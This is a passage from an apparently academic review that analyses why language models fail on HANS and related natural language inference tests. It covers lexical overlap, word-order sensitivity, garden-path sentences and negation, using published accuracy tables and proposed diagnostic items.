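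A single new word can explain the jump. One SNLI premise describes two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball, and its hypothesis changes "men" to "women". The overlap is about 92%, but the changed word is enough to reject the hypothesis. At full overlap, the hypothesis has no new words, so the difference must lie in how the words are arranged. A model that compared words and answered "entailment" unless it found a mismatch would therefore do well just below full overlap and badly at full overlap, even though it doesn't measure the amount of overlap. The figure for full overlap should be treated with some caution because Rajaee and colleagues note that SNLI contains labelling errors, especially in its rarer kinds of pairs.

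In the study of 100 BERT copies, every copy got the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI items wrong. In one of these premises, a man left his horse Whitebelly behind and borrowed Gray Cloud. The hypothesis swaps the two horses and adds only one new word, "kept". McCoy and colleagues count such cases as further evidence for the lexical overlap rule, which predicts the answer "entailment". That is plausible, but the correct label is "contradiction", so copies that answered "neutral" would also have been wrong.

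Another experiment by Rajaee and colleagues suggests that BERT can acquire the "entailment" default without seeing full overlap during training. They first tested BERT without any NLI training by having it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. It was right on 57.5% of the entailed HANS items and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones, so it had no strong preference. They then trained it on small samples of NLI examples. With a sample size of 32, it was right on 98.3% of the entailed items and 3.3% of the non-entailed ones.

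Only about 0.6% of MNLI training pairs have full overlap, so a random sample of this size would usually contain none, even with 32 examples for each of the three labels. BERT must have extrapolated from something more general, such as a tendency for similar sentences to be entailments. This suggests that models don't learn the default only from the roughly 2,400 pairs with full overlap. Graded similarity may also help produce the default, even though the graded rule describes the fully trained model poorly.

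*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models tend to be less accurate on inferences about metaphors where overlap is lower and sentences are longer. Overlap and sentence length vary together across its datasets, and low overlap may also go with harder inferences, so this is only weak evidence that the models use an overlap rule.

### Prompted language models

The clearest evidence against the broad lexical overlap rule comes from language models that receive the task as a written instruction. In the 2024 tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 was right on every non-entailed lexical overlap item, and a model that followed that rule would have been wrong on them. GPT-4 was also right on 96.7% of the entailed lexical overlap items, so it cannot have answered "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis was not an unbroken stretch of the premise.

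The table gives accuracy (%) on non-entailed items, then on entailed items. "Direct" means the model answered immediately, and "stepwise" means the prompt asked it to reason step by step before answering.

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 100 / 96.7 | 73.5 / 95.8 | 80.0 / 96.7 |
| GPT-4, stepwise | 100 / 94.0 | 61.3 / 98.0 | 94.0 / 96.0 |
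| Gemini-Pro, direct | 97.7 / 81.3 | 48.6 / 88.6 | 47.2 / 77.9 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 96.2 / 53.9 | 73.9 / 57.9 | 75.9 / 48.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B, direct | 96.8 / 94.3 | 39.9 / 99.7 | 11.1 / 83.9 |
| LLaMA3-70B, stepwise | 99.1 / 79.2 | 58.2 / 93.9 | 71.6 / 48.5 |

LLaMA3-70B with a direct prompt comes closest to matching whole phrases. It handled lexical overlap items well whatever the correct answer was, but failed on most non-entailed subsequence items and nearly all non-entailed constituent items. A one-way constituent rule, combined with a weaker tendency to match word sequences, would give this result. Stepwise reasoning removed this pattern, but the model still had difficulty. Its accuracy rose by about 60 points on non-entailed constituent items and fell by 35 on entailed ones, so much of the change was a shift toward answering "non-entailment".

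GPT-4's errors with a stepwise prompt fit none of the three rules. It did well on lexical overlap and constituent items and made most of its errors on subsequence items. But a model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise should also fail on constituent items, because their hypotheses are unbroken stretches too.

The prompt can also change which rule fits the same trained model. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved MNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the three groups of non-entailed items fell from 84% to 39%, from 58% to 23% and from 40% to 9%. LLaMA2-Chat-70B fell from 41%, 54% and 35% to between 2% and 4% in every group, the same pattern DA and ESIM showed in 2019. A description of the rule a model follows therefore has to include the prompt.

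Under stepwise prompts, models gave quite different explanations for the same wrong label. For "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro called the two statements "syntactically identical", which sounds like matching a word sequence. In another case, the model misread the grammar of the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers". It restated the premise as doctors believing that the managers had introduced the bankers, and accepted the hypothesis "The managers introduced the bankers". Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

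Newer papers mostly report a single score for all of HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% for GPT-4o, both with no examples in the prompt and with five. If the model got every entailed item right, it scored 64% on the non-entailed ones. It could have scored 64% on each of the three types of non-entailed item, or 100% on the lexical overlap type and 46% on the other two. Only the second result would rule out the lexical overlap rule.

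Min and colleagues also added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning, which shows who did what to whom. GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS rose to 87%, but its accuracy on MNLI fell from 91% to 75%, and it answered "non-entailment" more often on both. They attribute the gain on HANS to the model becoming more sensitive to small differences between the sentences, not to better understanding.

Small models still do badly on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, scored 52.3%, barely above chance. The larger LLaMA and Qwen models that Gao and colleagues trained on MNLI in 2026 correctly classified fewer than half of the non-entailed items. Training on MNLI can therefore still produce a weaker form of the 2019 pattern in models far more capable than BERT. GPT-4's results make the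 broad overlap rule look unlikely in strong models without such training. They don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still use a sequence or phrase rule, because those models are well ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and an overall score would not reveal such a rule.

### Subsequence items as garden-path sentences

Errors on subsequence items may come more from misreading the sentence than from matching words. Three of the five non-entailed types are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis that later words overturn. In "The managers heard the secretary resigned", a reader first takes "the secretary" as what the managers heard. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", "the doctors" first looks like the object of "presented". In "The senators paid in the office danced", "paid" first looks like the main verb. In each case, the hypothesis states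 what the reader would believe after the wrong analysis.

People make such errors too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" and then answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) compares people and language models on comprehension questions about sentences like this. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered only 78% correctly, and stronger models tended to resemble people more closely. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) pairs each difficult sentence with a baseline sentence that lacks the difficulty. Its difficult sentences include all three garden-path types above, and the same design would suit HANS.

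This account would explain why GPT-4 with a stepwise prompt still failed on many subsequence items while passing the other two groups. Results from the 100 BERT copies also give it some support, since their mean accuracy ranged from 0% to 6% on the three garden-path types and from 7% to 12% on the other two. But the copies did badly on those other two types as well. "The managers near the scientist shouted" contains no comparable false lead, yet they still inferred "The scientist shouted" from it 88% of the time, so garden paths can at most add to BERT's failure, which has another cause.

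The human results on HANS do not settle the question. Crowdworkers made errors about equally often on entailed and non-entailed items, whereas a strong pull toward "entailment" would produce more errors on the non-entailed ones. But these error rates are averaged over all 30 sentence types, which could hide such a pull on three of them. The crowdworkers' 76% accuracy also comes from a selected group, since McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one of ten easy control questions. The three linguists' 97% accuracy shows that careful readers can recover from the false leads.

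Small edits to the premises could show whether a model misreads them or matches word sequences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences in which an added word or comma removes the ambiguity, as in "The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm" and "When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm". On HANS, the comma would be the more useful edit. In "The managers heard that the secretary resigned", the added word removes the ambiguity but also interrupts the sequence "the managers heard the secretary", so either account could explain a better score. In "Before the actors presented, the doctors arrived", the comma removes the ambiguity and leaves the word sequence intact. A model that had misread the sentence without the comma should now reject "The actors presented the doctors", while a model that matches word sequences and ignores punctuation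 should still accept it.

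## Does failure on reordered words mean that the model ignores word order?

A model may infer "The lawyer visited the doctor" from "The doctor visited the lawyer" for any of three reasons. It may not represent word order, meaning that its internal activity doesn't record which noun came before the verb. It may represent order but not use it for NLI. Or it may use order on most NLI items but follow the lexical overlap rule, defaulting to "entailment" when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

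A model that lacks information about word order gives the same NLI answers as one that has this information but never uses it for NLI, so no NLI test set can be used to distinguish them. Researchers would have to test the models on another task, train them further or examine their internal activity. A default answer for pairs in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise is easier to isolate, because it affects only some NLI items.

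### Order-blindness and the overlap rule

A model f is order-blind on a task if rearranging the words within a sentence never changes its answer. In symbols, f(p, h) = f(p′, h′) whenever p′ is a reordering of the premise p and h′ is a reordering of the hypothesis h.

A model that ignores word order doesn't have to follow the overlap rule. It can still use the meanings of words, for example to reject "The doctor is awake" after "The doctor is asleep". A model can also follow the one-way overlap rule and still use word order whenever the hypothesis contains a word that isn't in the premise.

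The two accounts also make different predictions about shuffling the words. If the model ignores word order, its answers should stay the same at every level of overlap. The one-way overlap rule predicts unchanged answers only at full overlap, which is rare in MNLI, so it can explain very little insensitivity to word order across MNLI as a whole.

The results from the 100 BERT copies are evidence against the idea that the model ignores word order completely. Such a model could not tell a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped, so if it accepted that a sentence entails itself, it would get every swap wrong. The copies got an average of 19% right.

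### Shuffling studies

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained RoBERTa and five other models on MNLI. They then made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, reordering the words of the premise and hypothesis separately so that no word kept its position. RoBERTa was right on 90.6% of the original pairs. For 98.7% of pairs, it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version.

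"At least one" out of 100 is a very weak criterion. A model that picked one of the three labels at random each time would score practically 100%, because its probability of missing on all 100 versions is (2/3)^100, or about 2 in a billion billion.

Two stricter measures are more informative. RoBERTa gave the correct label to more than a third of the reordered versions for 79.4% of pairs. Among pairs it had classified correctly in their original order, it kept the correct label on an average of 70.7% of reordered versions, whereas a model that ignored word order would keep it on all of them. The older model InferSent came closer to that, at 84.2%. RoBERTa also kept the correct label more often when more neighbouring words happened to stay together, which would not happen if it ignored word order.

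A model that keeps its label when the words are shuffled doesn't necessarily ignore order, because a reader can often guess the original sentence. Sinha and colleagues gave two NLI experts 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and the experts labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. Because the pairs were chosen this way, the experts' lower scores are little evidence of who is better at the task. But 58% is well above chance, which suggests that readers can often infer the label from the words alone.

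Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For each task, they kept only items the model had classified correctly, half with each label. They then shuffled one sentence per item, word by word or in longer chunks, or swapped two random nouns in it. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the three models.

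| Task | Words shuffled | Three-word chunks shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE (NLI with two labels) | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (is the sentence positive or negative?) | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
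| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

These percentages understate the models' sensitivity to word order. Half of the RTE items are non-entailments, and most remain so after shuffling, so even a model that used order perfectly would keep about 50% of its answers. If all the changes occurred on entailed pairs, the RTE models stopped labeling about 49% of those pairs as entailed after word shuffling and about 28% after a noun swap.

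The noun swaps are the closer parallel to HANS because they still produce normal sentences. On the same assumption, the models still accepted about 72% of the entailed pairs after a swap. Some swaps preserve the meaning, for example when "and" joins the two nouns, but most swaps probably change it. If RTE hypotheses usually contain at least one new word, this suggests that models also neglect order when overlap is incomplete, and an overlap default cannot be the whole explanation.

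The CoLA result is evidence against the claim that the models don't represent word order. When the same pretrained models were trained to judge grammar, they classified nearly every shuffled sentence as ungrammatical.

### Signs of order inside the models

A model may only need to notice that some neighbouring words don't belong together to spot a scrambled sentence, but it has to keep track of who did what to whom to get the swap items right.

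Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked for this information with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained probes to tell subjects from objects in ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences with the two nouns swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In the later layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes identified the roles correctly in both versions. When the researchers moved words by up to two places, the probes' accuracy fell to near chance on nouns in unusual roles, so approximate word order was not enough to identify those roles.

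This is good evidence that BERT represents order in simple active sentences. It also helps explain the shuffling results. Words such as "chef", "chopped" and "onion" have only one plausible arrangement, so a model rarely needs their order. HANS removes this cue by using nouns that could fill either role.

But the subject of a sentence does not always do the action. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is the subject but the lawyer did the saving. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the internal activity of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon on 94 sets of such sentences. Overall activity for "The lawyer saved the author" was more similar to that for "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same grammar, than to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. People's similarity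 ratings depended more on meaning. Yet some attention heads, components that pass information between words, tracked who did what in both active and passive sentences. The models therefore contain this information, but it has little influence on their overall representation of the sentence.

A probe shows that information about word order is available in the model, but not whether the model uses it to answer NLI items. Further training can test whether the model could easily start using that information.

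### Training on one transformation

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, compared two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. Under the "missed connection" hypothesis, BERT represents the relevant grammar but has seen too few MNLI examples that connect it to inference. A few examples of one construction should then improve performance on others too. Under the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis, BERT does not fully represent that grammar, so it would need many examples of each construction, and learning one would help little with the others.

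Each added training example used a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as its premise. Its non-entailed hypothesis was the same sentence with the subject and object swapped, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Sets of 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs were added to MNLI, and 15 copies of BERT were trained with each amount. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table gives mean accuracy (%) on HANS.

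| HANS items | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed swaps | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Non-entailed relative clauses, lexical overlap group | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Non-entailed prepositional phrases, lexical overlap group | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Non-entailed passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Entailed passives | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |
| All non-entailed subsequence items | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
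| All non-entailed constituent items | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

The rise from 33% to 83% on relative clauses is the strongest support for a missed connection, the view that BERT represents word order but doesn't use it for NLI, because the added pairs were simple swaps. Accuracy fell by only 10 points, from 99% to 89%, on entailed items with relative clauses that modify the subject, such as "The actors that danced", so BERT did not merely learn to answer "non-entailment" more often.

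The results on subsequence items are less encouraging. Among items with relative clauses, accuracy rose from 7% to 13% on the non-entailed ones but fell from 99% to 71% on the entailed ones. That looks more like a general shift toward answering "non-entailment" than better use of grammar. An exception was the type of item that includes the sentence about managers who heard that the secretary resigned, on which accuracy rose from 2% to 50%.

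Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not represent passives well enough for a small number of examples to help. In the passive items, a sentence like "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators" but not "The senators helped the managers". Both hypotheses have the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give both the same answer, and its accuracies on the two kinds of item would add up to about 100%. Without added pairs, BERT fits this pattern, with accuracies of 100% on the true hypotheses and 1% on the false ones. With 1,215 added pairs, the accuracies are 67% and 13%, which add up to only 80%. BERT then accepted the false hypotheses more often (87%) than the true ones (67%), so word order affected its answers, but in the wrong direction.

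A likely reason is that the added pairs taught BERT to compare grammatical subjects, perhaps by rejecting any hypothesis whose subject differs from the premise's. That rule works for swaps but fails for passives, which keep the meaning only if the subject changes. The failure may reflect a poor representation of passives, a misleading rule learned from the added pairs, or both. With passive sentences added instead of swaps, BERT still got only 1% of the non-entailed passives right.

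### Training models to flag shuffled text

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, trained models to detect shuffled text. They added as many shuffled examples as ordinary ones, shuffling single words or chunks of two or three, and gave the shuffled examples a new label, "invalid". After training, BERT flagged at least 94% of shuffled MNLI pairs and only about 1% of normal ones.

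It also did better on HANS, which contains no shuffled text. Accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% on the non-entailed subsequence items and from 2.7% to 11.5% on the non-entailed constituent items. Accuracy also rose substantially on the non-entailed lexical overlap items but fell on the entailed ones.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues call the fall surprising and suggest that BERT may no longer be using the overlap shortcut. If so, BERT lost some correct answers that had come from the shortcut. A general shift toward "non-entailment" is a less likely cause, because BERT still got more than 99.5% of the entailed subsequence and constituent items right. In those items, unlike the lexical overlap ones, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The training may have moved BERT from matching words toward matching word sequences, which is a plausible effect of examples that penalise broken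 sequences.

BERT may also have labelled some of the odder HANS sentences, such as "The tourists by the actor called the authors", as "invalid". That label would be an error on an entailed item, but it would count as correct on a non-entailed item if the scoring treats every label other than "entailment" as non-entailment. Counting the "invalid" answers would show how much this affects the scores.

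Min and colleagues had also tried shuffled pairs with random labels and found no reliable gain. They concluded that grammatical transformations are essential. The later result makes that conclusion doubtful, though the later experiment used far more shuffled examples and labeled them consistently.

### Reorderings that keep the meaning

If a test contains only word swaps that change the meaning, a model can pass it by rejecting every pair whose word order differs. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) therefore includes both reorderings that change the meaning and reorderings that keep it. Its task is paraphrase identification, which means deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Swapping words usually changes the meaning, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Translating a sentence into German and back usually keeps the meaning, as when "in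 1953" moves to the front. Five people judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

BERT, trained on ordinary question pairs from the website Quora, scored 90.5% on such pairs but 33.5% on PAWS pairs from the same source. About 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than always answering "paraphrase". Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its score to 85.0%. The same addition raised the score of a model that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words from 29.0% to just 30.0%.

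The order-blind model DA rose from 33.3% to 67.4%, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so DA may mostly have changed its default answer. DIIN, a small network without BERT's extensive pretraining, reached 83.8%, so a network can evidently learn to use order from thousands of examples. Success after that much training therefore does not show that the network represented order beforehand. Min and colleagues used only a few hundred swaps, which makes their result better evidence of that.

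German allows a more tightly controlled test because its case endings often mark who did what. "Der Arzt warnt den Kunden" means that the doctor warns the client, and so does "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt", with the object first. "Der Kunde warnt den Arzt" reverses the roles. In *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?*, Reinig and Markert (2023) paired each of 16,971 premises with one reordered hypothesis that kept the meaning and one that reversed the roles. Two smaller BERT models labelled nearly all the hypotheses as entailed, whatever their meaning. A larger one was right on 88% of the entailments and 27% of the non-entailments.

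After training on pairs from 1,037 of the premises, the larger model scored 99.98% on the rest. Reinig and Markert then tested it on hypotheses that reversed the roles and put the object first, such as "Den Arzt warnt der Kunde". Accuracy averaged 23% and varied widely between training runs. In the added training pairs, every hypothesis with the object first had been an entailment. The model had apparently learned to use that order as a cue for "entailment", regardless of who warned whom.

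### Newer language models

GPT-4's near-perfect results on the lexical overlap items of HANS rule out strict order-blindness. Results on other tasks vary much more.

Some newer models are too sensitive to word order. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged phrases in maths questions written in Hindi and Malayalam, which both have fairly free word order. Accuracy fell in all six models they tested. When the models reasoned step by step in Hindi without worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 84.0% to 73.6% and Llama 3.1 8B from 56.6% to 25.4%. A model that ignored word order would have given the same answers. Some of the drop may come from questions that the reordering made unclear, because a program chose the new orders at random within certain limits and another language model checked the results.

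*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, by contrast, suggests that models can sometimes manage without word order. In this 2026 paper, models had to extract the answer to a competition maths problem from a written chain of reasoning. Accuracy was still between 62% and 90% when the words of the chain were shuffled, but fell below 3% when random words replaced them. However, a chain of reasoning may state the answer outright, and finding it there takes little grammar.

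In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Without step-by-step reasoning, none restored more than about 31%, although models often explained the meaning correctly. This tests whether a model can produce the right order, not whether it uses the order it receives, so we can infer little from it about NLI.

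### Items that would separate the claims

A better NLI test would include reorderings that keep the meaning and reorderings that change it, each with both full and partial word overlap. It should also include passives, to catch models that rely only on whether the nouns have changed places. The items below use "physician" as a new word that is a near-synonym of "doctor".

| Premise | Overlap | Hypothesis that keeps the meaning | Hypothesis that changes it |
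|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday the doctor visited the lawyer. | full | The doctor visited the lawyer yesterday. | The lawyer visited the doctor yesterday. |
| Yesterday the doctor visited the lawyer. | partial | The physician visited the lawyer yesterday. | The lawyer visited the physician yesterday. |
| Yesterday the lawyer was visited by the doctor. | full | The doctor visited the lawyer yesterday. | The lawyer visited the doctor yesterday. |
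| Yesterday the lawyer was visited by the doctor. | partial | The physician visited the lawyer yesterday. | The lawyer visited the physician yesterday. |

The next table gives the predicted answers to the two hypotheses in each row, with E for entailment and N for non-entailment.

| Model | Active, full | Active, partial | Passive, full | Passive, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses order correctly | E, N | E, N | E, N | E, N |
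| Order-blind | E, E | same answer twice | same answer twice | same answer twice |
| Defaults to "entailment" at full overlap, otherwise uses order | E, E | E, N | E, E | E, N |
| Checks only whether the nouns keep their order | E, N | E, N | N, E | N, E |

The partial-overlap items separate order-blindness from an overlap default. They work only if the model treats a doctor as a physician, which researchers can check with a pair that has no reordering. If the model is order-blind on all four rows, researchers can train it on a few hundred active swaps and test it on the passives. If it then accepts the true hypotheses and rejects the false ones, it probably already had the word-order information but wasn't using it. If it fails, it may lack the representation it needs, or it may have learned the wrong rule from the swaps, so the training set should also include reorderings that keep the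 meaning.

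## Do negation words or sentence length explain the errors?

Negation words such as "no" and "not" cannot cause the errors on HANS, because its templates don't use them. But on similar items they account for most of the correct answers, so they can make a model look better than it is. Length is a more plausible cause of the HANS errors, since nearly every hypothesis is shorter than its premise. However, a rule based on length fails where length varies.

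### Correct answers that depended on negation

In the pilot study for HANS, McCoy and Linzen used premises in which "heard", "believed", "felt" or "claimed" introduces a whole clause. The hypothesis stops after the subject of that clause, so the premise "They heard the tapes are of no importance" is paired with the hypothesis "They heard the tapes." They built the premises from words and clauses in the MNLI training data so that unfamiliar material could not explain a failure. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 pairs, and the researchers kept the 88 that two workers found sensible and labelled as non-entailed.

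The five models were the same kind of neural network but differed in what they had learned before the final NLI training. The table gives their accuracy (%).

| Earlier training | MNLI | 88 items | 88 items without negation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on MNLI | 75 | 8 | 1 |
| Assigning grammatical categories to words | 67 | 17 | 3 |
| Generating images from captions | 61 | 24 | 3 |
| Language modelling | 72 | 6 | 0 |
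| None (random weights in the sentence encoder) | 73 | 3 | 1 |

Deleting the negation words does not change the correct answer. "They heard the tapes are of importance" still does not entail "They heard the tapes", because people can hear that tapes matter without listening to them. The hypothesis also remains an unbroken stretch of the premise. A model that can interpret the construction should be right both times, and one that uses only the subsequence rule should be wrong both times. A model that answers "non-entailment" because the premise contains a negation should go from right to wrong. Across the five models, about 51 of the 440 answers were correct before the deletion and about 8 afterwards, so most of the correct answers depended on the negation words.

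The model trained on image captions did worst on MNLI and best on the 88 items, but after the deletion it was right on about three items. Without this control, the results would have suggested a false ranking and could have looked like evidence that captions teach grammar.

The models probably combined two rules, accepting a hypothesis that was an unbroken stretch of the premise but rejecting it if the premise contained an extra negation. About half of MNLI's exceptions to the overlap rule would teach them the second rule. The experiment does not show how often that rule causes errors. Measuring this would require entailed items with an irrelevant negation in the premise, such as "They heard the tapes with no difficulty" paired with "They heard the tapes."

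### Adding a phrase to MNLI items

A different negation rule is to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a word such as "not" or "never". To test for this rule, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct label because the phrase is always true. In a second test they added "and true is true", which contains no negation word. In a third, they added "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise.

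Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the tests with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained language model. The table gives accuracy (%) for these three models and three of the six from the 2018 study. CBOW, like DA, does not use word order.

| Model | Original items | "and true is true" in hypothesis | "and false is not true" in hypothesis | "and true is true" five times in premise |
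|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2018 model | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |

The best 2018 model lost 34.7 points with the negation phrase and 27.0 points with the phrase that has no negation word. The change of phrase therefore explains at most 7.7 points, so the full loss overstates the evidence for a negation rule. Across all nine models in the two studies, the two losses differed by 3 to 11 points.

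The remainder does not isolate the effect of "not", because the negation phrase is also one word longer and introduces "false", which might suggest a contradiction. The remainder could also understate the effect of "not" on an ordinary sentence, since "not" cannot add an error where the rest of the phrase has already caused one. A closer comparison would be between "and red is not green" and "and red differs from green", which are both true, have five words and name the same colours.

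Both phrases also make the hypothesis longer, reduce the share of its words that occur in the premise, and end it with an odd remark. In crowdsourced data, long hypotheses and low overlap are both associated with "neutral", so the first two changes push a model toward that label. The odd remark had little effect on people, whose labels agreed with the correct ones on 91% of the items with "and true is true" in the hypothesis. It may still affect a model that has never seen such a sentence in training.

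### Which wrong labels the models chose

If "not" triggers the answer "contradiction", models should wrongly give that answer more often when the negation phrase is added. Naik and colleagues found no such increase over the original items. Instead, all the models they examined wrongly answered "neutral" more often, which fits an effect of lower word overlap better than a negation rule.

The phrase without negation had a similar effect, though its size varied by model. The reported error shares imply that InferSent's wrong "neutral" answers rose from about 10% of all items to 43%, while its other errors fell from 19% to 7%. For the best 2018 model, wrong "neutral" answers rose from about 9% to 23%, but its other errors also rose, from 17% to 30%. A fall in overlap is therefore a good explanation for InferSent but only a partial one for the best model.

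The comparison with the original items could also hide an effect of "not". Adding any phrase might make a model less likely to answer "contradiction", while "not" makes it more likely again. These effects could cancel out, leaving the number of wrong contradictions unchanged. Comparing the labels for the two added phrases would reveal the effect of "not", because both phrases have the general effect but only one contains the negation.

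The newer models' errors were not mainly wrong "contradiction" labels either. On the items with the negation phrase, Aspillaga and colleagues report that 93% of BERT's errors and 91% of XLNet's were entailments labelled "neutral", while 85% of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labelled "entailment". The same kinds of error were also the most common when the added phrase was "and true is true". The paper's figures suggest that the models are fragile to added phrases in general and do somewhat worse when the phrase contains a negation. Aspillaga and colleagues, however, conclude that the models are fragile to attacks with strong negation words.

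Overlap doesn't easily explain RoBERTa's errors either. The added phrase lowers the overlap, which should make "entailment" less likely, yet RoBERTa predicted it too often. Perhaps the obviously true phrase made RoBERTa more likely to label the whole hypothesis as entailed.

Another experiment counts against both length and overlap as explanations for these losses. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. A single copy reduced XLNet's accuracy by about 20%, but further copies restored it almost to its original level. Each copy makes the hypothesis longer and reduces its overlap with the premise, so under either rule accuracy should have kept falling or at least stayed low. XLNet may have treated a single copy as part of the content and repeated copies as noise.

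Naik and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" inserted in the hypothesis. A simple network then scored 68.9% on test items with that phrase, close to its 70.2% on the original items, but only 49.0% when the phrase was "and green is not red". Since both phrases contain "is not", the network had apparently learned to disregard the first phrase rather than any irrelevant "not".

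### Large language models in 2024

The Shortcut Suite, which Yuan and colleagues used in 2024, includes a similar negation test. They added one of six phrases, such as "and green is not red" or "and nothing comes from nothing", to the end of each hypothesis. For a separate position test, they placed phrases such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis.

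With a direct prompt, GPT-4 scored 85.6% on the original items, 54.3% on the negation test and 67.4% on the position test. It lost 31.3 points on the negation test and 18.2 points on the position test, whose added phrases contain no negation. These losses are harder to compare than those in the 2018 study, because the position phrases appear in groups of five and half of them are in the premise.

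Yuan and colleagues also give scores for each position, which closely match the averages for stepwise prompts. With such a prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.3% on the original items, 71.2% with five copies of a phrase without negation at the end of the hypothesis, and 58.3% with one negation phrase there. GPT-4 therefore lost about 10 of the 23 points without any negation word. The other 13 may be due to negation or to the number of copies, since XLNet recovered when the phrase was repeated.

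The labels support a negation rule more strongly here than they did in 2018. GPT-4 and LLaMA2-Chat-13B both answered "contradiction" more often on the negation test than on the original items. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that these models link negation words with contradiction. Their reading is reasonable, but one of the six phrases, "and history never change", is ungrammatical and arguably false. A model could reject a hypothesis because of this phrase's meaning rather than because it contains the word "never". Separate results for each phrase would show how much this one affected the overall result.

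Negation can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy much. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 54.3% on the original items and 54.6% on the negation test, but it answered "entailment" too often on the original items. If negation moved some of its answers to "contradiction", that could have corrected about as many errors as it caused.

### Relevant and irrelevant negations

In all these tests, the added or deleted negation does not affect the correct label. A model that ignored every negation would pass them, despite treating "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" as the same, so a high score does not show that a model understands negation. A low score may still show that it overreacts to negation.

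*ScoNe* (2023) addresses this with sets of six related items. Each item contains up to two negations, and none, one or both of them affect the label. In each example below, the hypothesis is the premise with "a dog" changed to "an animal". The last three columns give the predictions of a model that ignores negation, one that answers "non-entailment" whenever it finds a negation, and one that reverses its answer once for each negation, wherever it occurs.

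| Negations | Premise | Correct | Ignores negation | Any negation means N | Each negation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The farmer owns a dog. | E | E | E | E |
| One, irrelevant | The farmer, who is not rich, owns a dog. | E | E | N | N |
| One, relevant | The farmer does not own a dog. | N | E | N | N |
| Two, both irrelevant | The farmer, who is not rich and not young, owns a dog. | E | E | N | E |
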